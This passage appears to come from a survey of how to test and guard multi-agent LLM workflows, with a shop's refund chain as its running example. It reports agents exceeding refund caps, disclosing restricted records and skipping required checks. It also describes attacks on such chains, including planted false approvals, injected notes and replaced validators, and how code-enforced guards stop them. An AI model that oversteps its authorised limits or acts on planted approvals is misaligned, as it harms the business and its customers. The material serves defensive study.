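### How many of the failures were local

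When a workflow with several agents fails, the interaction between them may not be the cause. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, separates failures that would happen without any interaction from those that interaction makes more likely and those that exist only when agents are combined. Researchers can tell them apart by removing the interaction and seeing what changes. Ma and colleagues did not do this for the compensation cap. They varied the pressure on the agents but always divided the five tickets among five agents, so nobody knows how often one agent with the same targets would have overpaid.

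The records suggest it might have done so quite often. The total exceeded the cap in 48 runs, including one that did not meet the stricter definition in the table. In about 33 of the 48, the agent whose payment pushed the total over the cap could already see the earlier total. Only six had searched for the policy, and only one acknowledged the cap. In one run, earlier payments had reached exactly $40 when the billing agent read the total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid $15.

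Ma and colleagues still count such a run as an interaction failure, because the total depends on payments by several agents. That describes the harm fairly, but an engineer could easily reproduce the mistake with the billing agent alone by giving it a handbook containing the cap, a ledger showing $40 and a customer asking for money, then checking whether it pays.

The other four workflows also contain a local omission or a poor decision by one agent:

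- The specialists never asked what the employee was allowed to see, although they had a tool that would have told them. They used it in 6 of the 90 runs, always for other questions and always after reading the restricted record. The tool's description mentioned only sending a question to a colleague, so they may not have known what it could do.
- In the 480 main runs of the outage workflow, 42 reviewers looked at none of the relevant evidence. All 42 reached the wrong conclusion, and 37 blamed the supplier. Of the 438 who did look, only two blamed the supplier.
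- The orchestrator chose a reviewer who could not read the company's policies. A rule that contracts go to the legal reviewer would forbid this.
- The first agent in the discount workflow turned a personal inclination into something firmer, which a policy on summaries could forbid.

A company could write each of these requirements into one agent's policy and test that agent separately. The experiment supports separate testing more than its framing suggests, as long as the company tests for the right things. The service agents would have passed a test of their $20 limit in all 47 runs that broke the cap. Some workflows also need to be redesigned, because a specialist cannot respect an employee's permissions if it can't learn them from the handoff or a clearly described tool.

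In the violations that Kurady and colleagues define, by contrast, every agent does everything its policy requires, so more thorough tests of the existing policies would never find them. The insurer would have to write a new policy, such as one requiring the agent that records a late claim to send the account back for another check. An engineer could then test that agent alone by giving it an account with $210,000 of losses and a new claim for $75,000.

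So whether any agent has made a local mistake depends on how the company has written its policies, and rewriting them can turn a violation of the whole workflow into an ordinary breach by one agent. Wu and Gong prove a second result that helps show when this works. It covers rules under which extra information can never make a forbidden action acceptable. If an agent has all the information such a rule depends on and can see the proposed action, its own check will detect the violation. In the Titan example, the engineering agent knows that the project is secret, so it could stop the email if it saw the draft before it was sent.

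### Giving a whole-case rule to individual agents

The shop can apply this to its cap. Both the refund agent and the reply agent give customers something of value, so each needs to read the record of all refunds and credits from the past 30 days. Each also needs a rule against taking the total above $120 without a manager's approval. After a $100 refund, the reply agent could then offer at most $20. The engineer can test each agent separately, using records with totals just below, at and above the cap.

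Some failures would remain. Suppose a customer returns two $80 items on the same afternoon and the chain handles them as separate cases. Both cases reach the refund agent before either payment appears in the record, so it finds no earlier refunds and pays both, for a total of $160. Kurady and colleagues classify such timing problems as ordinary software defects rather than compositional violations, but the shop has to test two cases at once to find them.

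Context collapse is also hard to attribute to one agent, because the information that would reveal the problem is gone by the time the last agent decides. For a refund, it would cost the shop little to keep the customer's original message and let the reply agent read it. But for a long insurance application, Kurady and colleagues concede that deciding again from the original documents costs nearly as much as not automating the decision.

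A rule about a customer's total also depends on knowing which payments went to the same customer. Someone with two accounts could receive $120 on each, and both agents would calculate correctly from the records they had. A test of the whole chain would also miss this unless it included a customer with two accounts.

End-to-end tests need the same care in deciding what to measure. A test that checks only whether the customer's problem was solved would count a $125 payment as a success. Speed can be just as misleading. In the outage workflow, reports took 36 minutes on average when the powerful vice president had blamed the supplier, because the agents investigated less, and 43 to 44 minutes otherwise. A useful test of the refund chain has to add up the payments and compare them with the cap, so someone must write down the rules for the whole case before either kind of testing can check them.

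The shop has to run the whole chain and read the records as well as the scores to find failures that nobody has thought of, such as the credits that one agent refused and another paid anyway.

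## The case for limits enforced in code and for shorter chains

Tests only sample what a model does, so the refund agent may break a rule on the next case even after thousands of clean runs, and a new model or prompt requires new tests. An authorization check in code avoids this weakness. If the payment tool refuses every refund above $100 that has no entry in the approvals log, nothing written in a handoff can get one through. A similar argument favours using fewer agents, because each handoff is a chance to lose a restriction or present a guess as fact.

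Before sending money, the shop's payment tool would look up the purchase date, count the days, search the log for a manager's approval if the amount required one, and add up the customer's refunds and credits from the past 30 days. Handling one payment per customer at a time would also prevent the case in which two $80 refunds on the same afternoon together exceeded the $120 cap. The tool that issues store credit would need the same check on the 30-day total.

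### When the reviewing agent has already failed

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of check on a four-agent chain. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, which gathers information, then to a validator, which approves or rejects the task, and then to an executor, which carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. Only the researcher and the validator use a language model. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were legitimate and 24 were tasks the executor should never carry out. The chain ran each task three times with different random seeds.

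The executor's authorization check has two parts. The first requires a signed token, a code showing that the approval was issued for this task and has not been used before. The second uses the proposed action and the records involved to determine whether policy permits the action, regardless of what the agents concluded.

The researchers tried two attacks. In one, they replaced the validator with a routine that had the token-signing key and approved everything. In the other, the researcher agent retrieved a document falsely stating that someone had already approved the task. They measured how often the executor carried out a forbidden task (the unsafe action rate) and how often a forbidden task got past the validator's review (the judgment bypass rate).

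| Attack | Authorization check | Reviewer bypassed | Forbidden tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| False approval in a document | On, with a filter | 4% | 0% | 7% |

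Safin and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had failed completely and tested whether the forbidden action would still happen. It happened every time without the check and never with it. The replacement routine never called a language model, so the bypass rate had to be 100% and is not a finding about language models.

The policy check provided all of this protection. In a smaller experiment with one seed, the token alone did not help, because the attacker had the key and could sign a valid token. The policy check alone protected the database as well as both parts together. A token may still be useful against an attacker without the key, but the researchers did not test that. In the shop, a genuine signature from the intake agent would prove where a refund request came from, but the payment tool would still have to check whether the refund was allowed.

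The zero in the table is also less surprising because the policy check initially used the same labels that the researchers used to score the tasks. They repeated the experiment with a separately written list of permitted actions and again saw no forbidden task carried out. But the same team wrote that list, and it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. A company's first attempt to write its refund rules in code is unlikely to be as accurate.

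The false approval never caused the validator to approve a forbidden task, but it unexpectedly made the validator reject about half of the legitimate ones. The authorization check did not cause these rejections, since it acts only after the validator approves a task. The difference between 59% and 49% is probably due to chance.

Safin and colleagues reduced the problem with a filter, another call to the same model, placed between the researcher and the validator. It removed only statements claiming that someone had already reviewed or approved the task. The share of legitimate tasks that were blocked fell from 49% to 7%. With the filter in place, the validator approved about one in 24 forbidden tasks, all of which the policy check stopped. The planted statements were easy to recognise, so the filter would probably do worse against subtler ones. Subtler statements would not affect the policy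 check, because it never reads the retrieved documents.

### Guards on customer-service tasks

*LEANGUARD* describes a guard that checks every tool call against rules written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. The rules can refer to the company's records and to earlier events, so a rule can require an agent to look up an order before changing it. If the guard cannot find the information it needs, it refuses the call. The researchers tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks each. No forbidden call went through with the guard in place, whereas the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record without it.

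The guard slightly reduced task completion. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without it and 68.9% with it when they learned only that a refused call had not run. When the refusal also included the broken rule and a suggested next step, they completed 70.9%, a difference from the unguarded rate that could be due to chance. The guard also stopped 338 attempts to change records without the customer's confirmation, a breach that final-state scoring can miss. Because it records each attempt before the tool runs, an agent whose payment confirmation never arrives cannot simply pay again.

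Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide is less strict, because a language model does the checking. Whenever the customer writes, this second model reads the conversation, finds the first unfinished step in a graph of the company's policy and tells the agent what to do next. Kang and colleagues compared it with their earlier guard, PolicyGuard, which checks a change only when the agent is about to make it. All three versions used GPT-5.4.

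| Measure | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks completed in all four attempts | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail tasks completed in all four attempts | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom tasks completed in all four attempts | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
| Airline near misses | 25.4% | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| Retail near misses | 47.6% | 47.3% | 34.7% |

The near-miss figures are the share of changes in successful runs for which the agent skipped a look-up the policy required. They are higher than the 8% to 17% in the *Near-Miss* experiment partly because they are a share of those changes rather than of whole conversations.

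PolicyGuard improved the airline score by 12 points but did not reduce near misses. A company that looked only at completed tasks would have concluded that its agent now followed the policy more closely. PolicyGuide reduced near misses in both domains, though more than a third of the retail changes still lacked a required look-up. It helped most with telecom tasks, where the agent must guide the customer through long sequences of repairs. The small differences on retail tasks could be due to chance.

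PolicyGuide also doesn't enforce a firm limit, because it blocks only the first unauthorized change after each customer message and then lets the agent try again. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat a blocked change immediately, every repeat went through. This design suits an agent that accepts correction, but a payment limit has to hold even when the agent ignores correction. PolicyGuide also adds about $0.40 to each conversation and makes conversations take five to six times as long.

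Code can replace the second model only for some rules. Kang and colleagues classified every requirement in the three τ²-bench policies by the information needed to check it. The proposed tool call alone was enough to check 14 of the 43 airline requirements, none of the 28 retail requirements and one of the 50 telecom requirements. Code that can also read the company's records can check more. Half of the retail requirements depend only on those records, but the other half depend at least partly on what the customer and agent said.

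Code guards can also block permitted actions. When Kang and colleagues ran ToolGuard's code guards on the airline tasks, single-attempt success rose from 87% to 97% on tasks where the agent had to refuse a change, but fell from 43% to 21% on tasks where it had to make one.

Sigdel and Baral (2026) measured this trade-off in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* at five levels of strictness, with 45 runs at each. Their system, Policy-First Tooling, checks calls to developer tools, such as those that edit files or run commands. They replayed recorded sequences of calls and deliberately made some of the calls unsafe or invalid.

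| Strictest check in use | Violations prevented | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.6% |
| Format of the call | 0% | 35.6% |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 35.6% |
| Limits on the call's details, cost and frequency | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| Human approval for risky calls, secrets removed from output | 68.1% | 6.7% |

The first two kinds of check prevented nothing. They would also prevent nothing in the refund chain, because a refund for an order that is too old is a correctly formatted call to a tool the refund agent is allowed to use.

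Completed tasks fell from 16 runs to 3, but the drop would probably be smaller for a customer-service agent. Sigdel and Baral used no language model, so nothing could read a refusal and correct the call. The guard in *LEANGUARD* returned the reasons for a refusal to a model that could try again, and task success barely changed.

How much a guard helps also depends on the agent's usual mistakes. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents office projects in which each step had to be done only once and in a certain order. They varied how the agent learned which steps were finished. Without step-by-step reasoning, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 38% of projects error-free when it had only the conversation. It completed 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with a direct instruction at each turn, and 98% when code also refused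 any step that was out of order or already done. In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step.

On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the same kind of guard raised that model's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, knowing when to act depended on recognising a cue in ordinary text. The guard's model sometimes misjudged this, and enforcing its judgement made the smaller agent perform worse than it did with no help. A company should therefore use a guard to enforce rules that depend on facts in its records, such as a purchase date, and not to decide whether a customer sounds distressed enough to deserve an exception.

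### The argument for fewer agents

Suppose each of the shop's four agents does its part correctly in 97% of cases, the failures are unrelated, and no agent catches another's mistake. The chain then handles about 88.5% of cases correctly (0.97⁴). A two-agent chain would do better if each agent did its larger job correctly in more than 94.1% of cases.

The shop could remove some handoffs without giving any agent a larger job. The records agent only retrieves and summarises an order, and a database query can fill in the date and price without a model. A program can also check the customer's one-time code and set the "verified" mark itself. These changes would remove the agent steps where the false purchase date and the skipped identity check began.

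Theory also gives a reason to expect handoffs to do harm. Processing a message cannot add information about its source, so an agent that reads a summary knows at most as much about the case as one that reads the original. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses this principle to argue that a single agent makes better use of a fixed amount of reasoning, provided that it uses all the text it is given. In experiments with three families of models, single agents matched or beat groups of agents on questions that required combining several facts. The theory also predicts that groups can catch up in some conditions, such as when a single agent has so much text that it overlooks parts of it. The long prompts in JourneyBench may be an example, since GPT-4o followed them less well than single steps.

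*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison on practical tasks, compares single agents with four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. On average, the teams performed about the same as single agents, but the results varied very widely. Teams with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. One agent looked up a recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third made the object, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

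Refunds resemble the planning task more than the financial one, because each step depends on the result of the one before. On a benchmark of ordinary business tasks, the teams did between 11% worse and 6% better than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked independently and 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong results. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. After the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency, error growth did not help predict performance.

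None of the six benchmarks included a customer. Yang and Shi (2026) simulated one in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, which compared a single agent with a team built from the same model over about 7,950 conversations on the τ²-bench tasks. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and an adviser answered questions about policy. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that met the main quality checks, and tied in the other. Overall, the single agents completed 70% of their conversations correctly and the teams 39%.

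The teams were not noticeably safer either. They made a forbidden change in 43 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the single agents, a difference that could be due to chance. But they made none of the required changes in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for the single agents.

Part of the gap comes from a limit on how much text the teams could generate. The limit was about four times what a single agent used in a fairly long conversation, and the teams reached it in 666 conversations. Yang and Shi removed it for the three combinations in which the single agent had been weakest. The team then matched the single agent in two of them, using 5.5 and 2.7 times as much text, but still scored 10 points lower in the third.

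The team also had a design fault. Its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and it sometimes ordered a change with a tool that did not exist. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix any such fault and repeat the experiment, but they tested the repair on only 15 tasks. Their result is therefore strong evidence against this team, but less so against teams in general. A fixed sequence like the refund chain, with narrow jobs and complete tool descriptions, might do better. Still, before dividing its work among several agents, a shop should check that one agent cannot do it just as well.

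### One agent with every permission

One objection to using a single agent is that it would need every permission now divided among the four. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* notes that OWASP counts "excessive agency", meaning more capability or permission than an agent needs, among the major security risks for language-model applications. In the four-agent chain, the agent that reads the customer's delivery instructions cannot send money. A single agent would have access to the payment tool when it read the planted note about an approved exception. It could also still ignore an instruction it can see, as GPT-5-mini did when it disclosed protected details from a full transcript.

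Limits enforced in code answer much of the objection about permissions, because the shop can attach permissions to each action instead of to each agent. The payment tool could accept only refunds on the verified customer's own orders, within 30 days of purchase and below the limit. At worst, a planted note could then make the agent refund an order that met these conditions but had not been returned. The tool could prevent that too by requiring a warehouse record that the parcel had arrived.

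But restricting permissions too broadly also blocks legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* also tested its guard on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, and let the agents read records but change almost nothing. The success rate of attacks in the user's own instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required a change, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%. A refund agent that can only read records is safe but can't issue refunds, so the shop has to write rules that distinguish good payments from bad ones.

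Dividing the work between agents gives some protection that a code check does not. If the shop makes a mistake in its payment rules, a reply agent without a payment tool still cannot exploit it. This works only if the reply agent also cannot ask the refund agent for money.

### Rules that a guard cannot enforce

A guard enforces only the rules it is given. If the shop encodes the 30-day rule and the $100 limit but forgets the $120 cap, the guard will let every $125 case through. The guard also has to cover every route to the action, unlike the bank's authorization check, which protected deposit accounts but not the services added later. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes from its guarantee any change that bypasses the control, such as a direct edit to the database.

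A guard also needs to check the current facts immediately before a payment, because an approval can go out of date. In an example by Bhadane and colleagues, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. A guard that checks only whether an approval exists will still let the payment through.

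Bhadane and colleagues propose storing the facts behind each approval and cancelling the approval if any of them changes. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, their system found 15 approvals that later events had made invalid. It held 14 of the actions in time and reversed the other. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it works better than a simple check at the moment of payment. Two of the four authors work for a company in this field.

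Most guards also don't check what the agent writes. The guard in *LEANGUARD* examines tool calls, so it cannot stop an attack that does its harm through the reply. In DTap's customer-service and travel scenarios, such attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the guard and 30.2% with it. Air Canada had to pay damages for a sentence on its website, which no check on a payment tool would have caught. The shop could use code to write the part of the email that states the amount and the deadline, based on the payment record and the written policy. The rest of the email would still need a test or a human reader.

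A guard that can only refuse actions also cannot make an agent take an action it has failed to take. If the refund agent wrongly turns away a customer whose order is 17 days old, it never calls the payment tool, so the guard has nothing to check. Finding these errors requires testing the agent with requests it should grant.

The guard needs testing too. The proofs in *LEANGUARD* establish that the program applies its rules as written, but not that the rules match the company's policy. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Two of the rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy, and they accounted for 164 of the 1,702 stopped calls. The guard also relied on a separate model to record whether the customer had confirmed a change, and that record was sometimes wrong.

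A guard written in ordinary code takes less work to test than an agent, because the engineer can run each case once instead of 300 times. Its mistakes are also consistent. If the code counts the thirtieth day as too late, the shop will refuse every customer who asks on that day.

The shop should also log the calls its guard refuses. Frequent refusals can mean that the rule is wrong or that the agent keeps breaking it. An agent that relies on the guard to stop its bad refunds will make the same mistakes with any tool the guard does not cover.

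## Do later agents catch earlier mistakes?

How much a company can rely on end-to-end tests depends largely on how often later agents correct earlier agents' mistakes. If they nearly always do, one agent's mistake rarely reaches a customer, and a good end-to-end score is reassuring. If they usually pass mistakes on, each agent's own reliability matters more. Experiments have found both patterns.

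### A simple model

Suppose that an agent spoils a correct case with probability p and repairs a wrong one with probability c. If x is the chance that the case is wrong after one step, the chance after the next step is

x(1 − c) + (1 − x)p.

The first term covers wrong cases that the agent fails to repair, and the second covers correct cases that it makes wrong. As the chain grows longer, the value approaches p/(p + c), where repairs and new mistakes balance. The table starts from a correct case and uses p = 0.05.

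| Chance of repair (c) | Wrong after one agent | Wrong after four agents | Wrong in a very long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 18.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 15.9% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 8.7% | 9% |

In a four-agent chain, raising the repair rate c from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts wrong results from 15.9% to 8.7%. Halving the error rate p and leaving c at 0.1 does about as well, at 8.3%. The two improved chains would score almost the same on an end-to-end test, but the one with the high repair rate is more fragile because it relies more on later agents to catch mistakes. If the shop replaced those agents with weaker ones, more mistakes would get through, as happened when a cheaper refund agent caught fewer skipped identity checks.

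The model assumes that every agent has the same p and c, that all mistakes are equally easy to repair, and that agents miss mistakes independently of one another. None of these assumptions is quite true. The refund agent can correct a wrong purchase date by looking it up, but it can't do the same for a wrong "verified" mark, and no agent can undo a payment that has already gone out.

Agents that use the same model are especially likely to miss the same mistakes. Suppose 100 wrong cases go through two reviewing agents in turn, and each would repair half of them on its own. If the agents' failures are unrelated, 25 wrong cases remain, but if both miss the same mistakes, 50 remain because the second agent repairs nothing the first missed.

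### False numbers in financial reports

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed 346 false numbers through a chain of AI agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency. Singh and Pawar altered the researcher's figures, for example by raising or lowering a dollar amount by 15% to 40%. The later agents could not see the filings.

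In a run of this chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 61% of the false numbers were still in the final report. Not all of the other 39% were corrected, because a writer can also drop a number while summarising. The reviewer made little difference, since 66% were present before its turn.

Singh and Pawar then put a program at each handoff that compared the numbers with reference figures and reported any errors it found to the next agent. Only 16% of the false numbers survived. The program missed 24.6% of them at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Singh and Pawar conclude that a mistake becomes much harder to catch once an agent has worked it into a calculation or a sentence.

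The escape probabilities measure the program's performance rather than the agents', and they exaggerate how much worse it did at later handoffs. All three are shares of the original 346 numbers, but earlier corrections had removed about three-quarters of these from the text by the third handoff. Of the false numbers still present at each handoff, the program missed roughly 22% at the first, 26% at the second and 57% at the third. It still did worst at the last handoff, but by a smaller margin than the escape probabilities suggest.

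A single check at the end left 58% of the false numbers in place, almost as many as remained with no check. The experiment's design made this nearly inevitable, because no agent ran after the check to act on its findings. A final check that could hold back the report would have done better.

Noticing a false number also did not guarantee a good report. In 87 of the 266 cases that the program caught, the report ended up with neither the false number nor the correct one.

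### Teams that adopted a false notice

*From Spark to Fire* reports the most pessimistic results. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents in six widely used software frameworks by giving the first or coordinating agent a plausible but outdated notice about where to find some data. In five of the frameworks, every agent relied on the notice in every run, even though some teams included a reviewer, and in the sixth, 89% of agents did.

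Xie and colleagues model this spread with an equation much like the one above. If sᵢ is the chance that agent i has adopted the error, its value after the next round is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. Here β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from one such colleague, and δ is the chance that it drops an error it already holds. The values that best fitted their data were 0.37 to 0.92 for β and at most 0.025 for δ, so the agents almost never recovered.

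For this fit, however, the "error" was a meaningless random code word, so the agents had no reason to reject it. The false notice was also part of an agent's standing instructions, which models normally follow and which have more authority than a mistake in an ordinary handoff.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted false claims into ordinary messages. Plain claims rarely reached the final output, but claims that resembled legitimate company instructions usually did. The agents could evidently reject some false information, but a wrong purchase date from the records agent looks exactly like a correct one.

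As a remedy, Xie and colleagues put a filter between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the filter blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence. It labels uncertain claims or, in stricter settings, checks them against an outside source.

The filter kept the false claim out of the final output in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strict it was, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. It used about 1.7 to 4.5 times as much text per usable result as self-review did. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the blocking, the false claim stayed out of the final output in only 3% of runs, about the same as with no protection. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls this kind of failure "detection without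 consequence".

### Chains in which errors shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found much more correction. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers scored every answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more unsupported claims. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last.

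They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Most of the rest disappeared. This suggests a repair rate of about 0.35, far above any in the *From Spark to Fire* fit.

Part of the improvement came from the choice of models, though. The published averages show that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains and Llama-3-70B always wrote last, so Llama may just make fewer unsupported claims. In a further test with other orders, which gives a fairer comparison, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last and 0.42 when it wrote first. Later agents therefore seemed to benefit from the earlier drafts, but less than the main result suggests.

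Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents deleted or "corrected" true claims. In a refund chain, a cautious agent could do similar harm by removing a correct date that the next agent needs. Agents can also go wrong without such prompting. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that answered medical questions incorrectly after receiving the right answer from another agent.

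### Repair and harm by role

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) recorded whether each later agent in a chain repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on it, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak ran eight combinations of three models on 673 questions about code, logic and general reasoning.

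| Model | Executor repaired | Executor spoiled | Critic repaired | Critic spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These percentages appear to be shares of all answers, including those that were already right, so they are lower than c would be. They also depend on which agent came before. Barrak concludes that Claude is an excellent executor and Gemini a weak corrector. But Claude sometimes followed GPT-4o, the least accurate planner, while Gemini as executor mostly followed another Gemini agent that had left few mistakes for it to correct.

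When GPT-4o filled all three roles, the chain got 11.0% of the code questions and 28.6% of the logic questions wrong. Those were also GPT-4o's error rates as planner, so the two later agents produced no net improvement. They did reduce errors on the general reasoning questions, from about 40% to 23%.

With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, the error rate fell to 0.8% on code questions and 19.4% on logic questions. Gemini alone had error rates of 0.8% and 15.5%. As critic, Gemini could see the original question, so it may have succeeded by answering the question again instead of finding the flaw in the other agents' work. On the logic questions, their wrong answers may even have misled it.

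### Different models can miss the same mistakes

The results from Barrak's all-GPT-4o chain are what one would expect if the agents shared blind spots. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for mathematical proofs, cites earlier findings that models favour their own output when judging and correct their own reasoning poorly without outside feedback. It gives both findings as reasons to use critics from several models.

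Using a different model to check the work helps only to a limited extent, because models often miss the same errors. Singh and Pawar asked four models to find the 346 false numbers in the researcher's output, again without the filings. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have missed about 23 of the same numbers, but they shared 45 misses. The other pairs also shared more misses than chance would produce.

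Some mistakes are hard for any model to detect. Gemini found 98% of the false percentages but only 70% of the false dollar amounts, because a cost that is 15% too high can still look normal for a large company. A reviewer would need the filing to notice the error.

### How often checks are missing or wrong

In many chains, no agent properly checks the work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular frameworks and created MAST, which classifies the ways teams of agents fail into 14 types. These fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification.

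*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses MAST, puts 23.5% of failures in the verification group. This consists of missing or incomplete checks (8.2% of all failures), incorrect checks (9.1%), and agents stopping too early (6.2%). These figures are shares of failures, so they do not show how often agents check each other's work successfully. They also vary between revisions of the classification, so *Maat* (2026) omits such percentages.

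Incorrect checks were much more common in runs that failed. With Gemini 3 Flash, they occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. The incorrect checks in successful runs did no visible damage, much like the near misses of single agents.

### What helps an agent catch a mistake

An agent is more likely to catch a mistake if it can see the original record. The later agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains had the original question, while those in Singh and Pawar's chain had only another agent's text. But Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* that access alone is not enough.

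Researchers gave an agent all the evidence it needed to answer a question, then compared its answers with and without a message from an earlier agent. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the message turned 297 of 2,667 correct answers (11%) into wrong ones. The researchers examined 82 of these cases closely and found that in 77, the agent had copied the earlier agent's mistake. It often cited the right evidence but still gave the wrong answer.

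The effect was larger when the earlier agent was wrong. In 92 such cases, all database-query tasks, GPT-4o-mini was right 17 times on its own but only 6 times (less than 7%) after reading the wrong answer. Agents did no better when they were told to prioritize the evidence, when the earlier agent's message was labeled as unverified, or when they answered once before reading it.

Gong and colleagues could not solve the problem by removing all messages, because correct messages helped a great deal. Purchase dates are easier to handle, because the shop can leave the date out of the handoff so that the refund agent must look it up instead of copying it.

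An explicit duty to check also helps if it is specific. Gong and colleagues got the best results when they told the agent exactly where the mistake was, and smaller gains from a general warning. Reviewers in *From Spark to Fire* had a general duty to evaluate the work but still accepted the false notice. In the simulated offices described earlier, a sales agent that had to decide whether to send an email stopped many false statements, while assistants that only passed answers on stopped almost no improper disclosures. The refund agent's instruction to check the purchase date in the database before paying is a good model because it specifies what to check, where and when.

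Where the check happens also matters. In Singh and Pawar's chain, the program at the first handoff caught 75% of the false numbers, and the two later programs raised the total only to 77%. A check should come while the information is still easy to compare with its source, and before anyone acts on it.

If a team has a coordinator, the coordinator's messages deserve the closest attention. Xie and colleagues found that an error starting with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one starting with an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16% of agents.

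### From research and coding to customer service

None of the four studies of spreading errors involved customers or payments, so their percentages are poor estimates for a refund chain. The researchers also planted most of the mistakes, and several of the models are now old.

Results from coding probably overstate how well later agents would catch mistakes in customer service. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can check code and that coding errors surface quickly, which is not true of most other work. A refund chain can check dates, prices and payments against the shop's database, but it has no comparable way to check what a customer meant.

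In one respect, mistakes may be easier to catch in the refund chain than in research and writing chains. Agents in research and writing chains turn numbers into calculations and then into prose, whereas a purchase date can pass through the refund chain unchanged, and the refund agent can check it against the database at any point.

Another advantage in customer service is that an agent can stop a case without knowing the right answer. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that reviewed answers to mathematics and science questions. When the models changed an answer, the new one was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The repair rate c is the chance of noticing a mistake multiplied by the chance of fixing it correctly, so an agent that notices 40% of mistakes and fixes a quarter of those has a c of 0.1.

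If the refund agent finds that two dates disagree, it can pass the case to a human, who can work out which date is right. The agent doesn't have to correct the error itself, so the chance that it notices an error is more useful to the shop than the chance that it corrects one, as long as it then stops the payment.

The shop can measure that number with the scripted handoffs described earlier, but it should count each kind of mistake separately, because an average would hide the kinds the agent rarely catches. If the agent stops 285 of 300 cases with a wrong date but only 30 of 300 with a false claim of approval, the shop knows it has to block false claims of approval in code.

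## Does an agent tested alone behave the same way in a chain?

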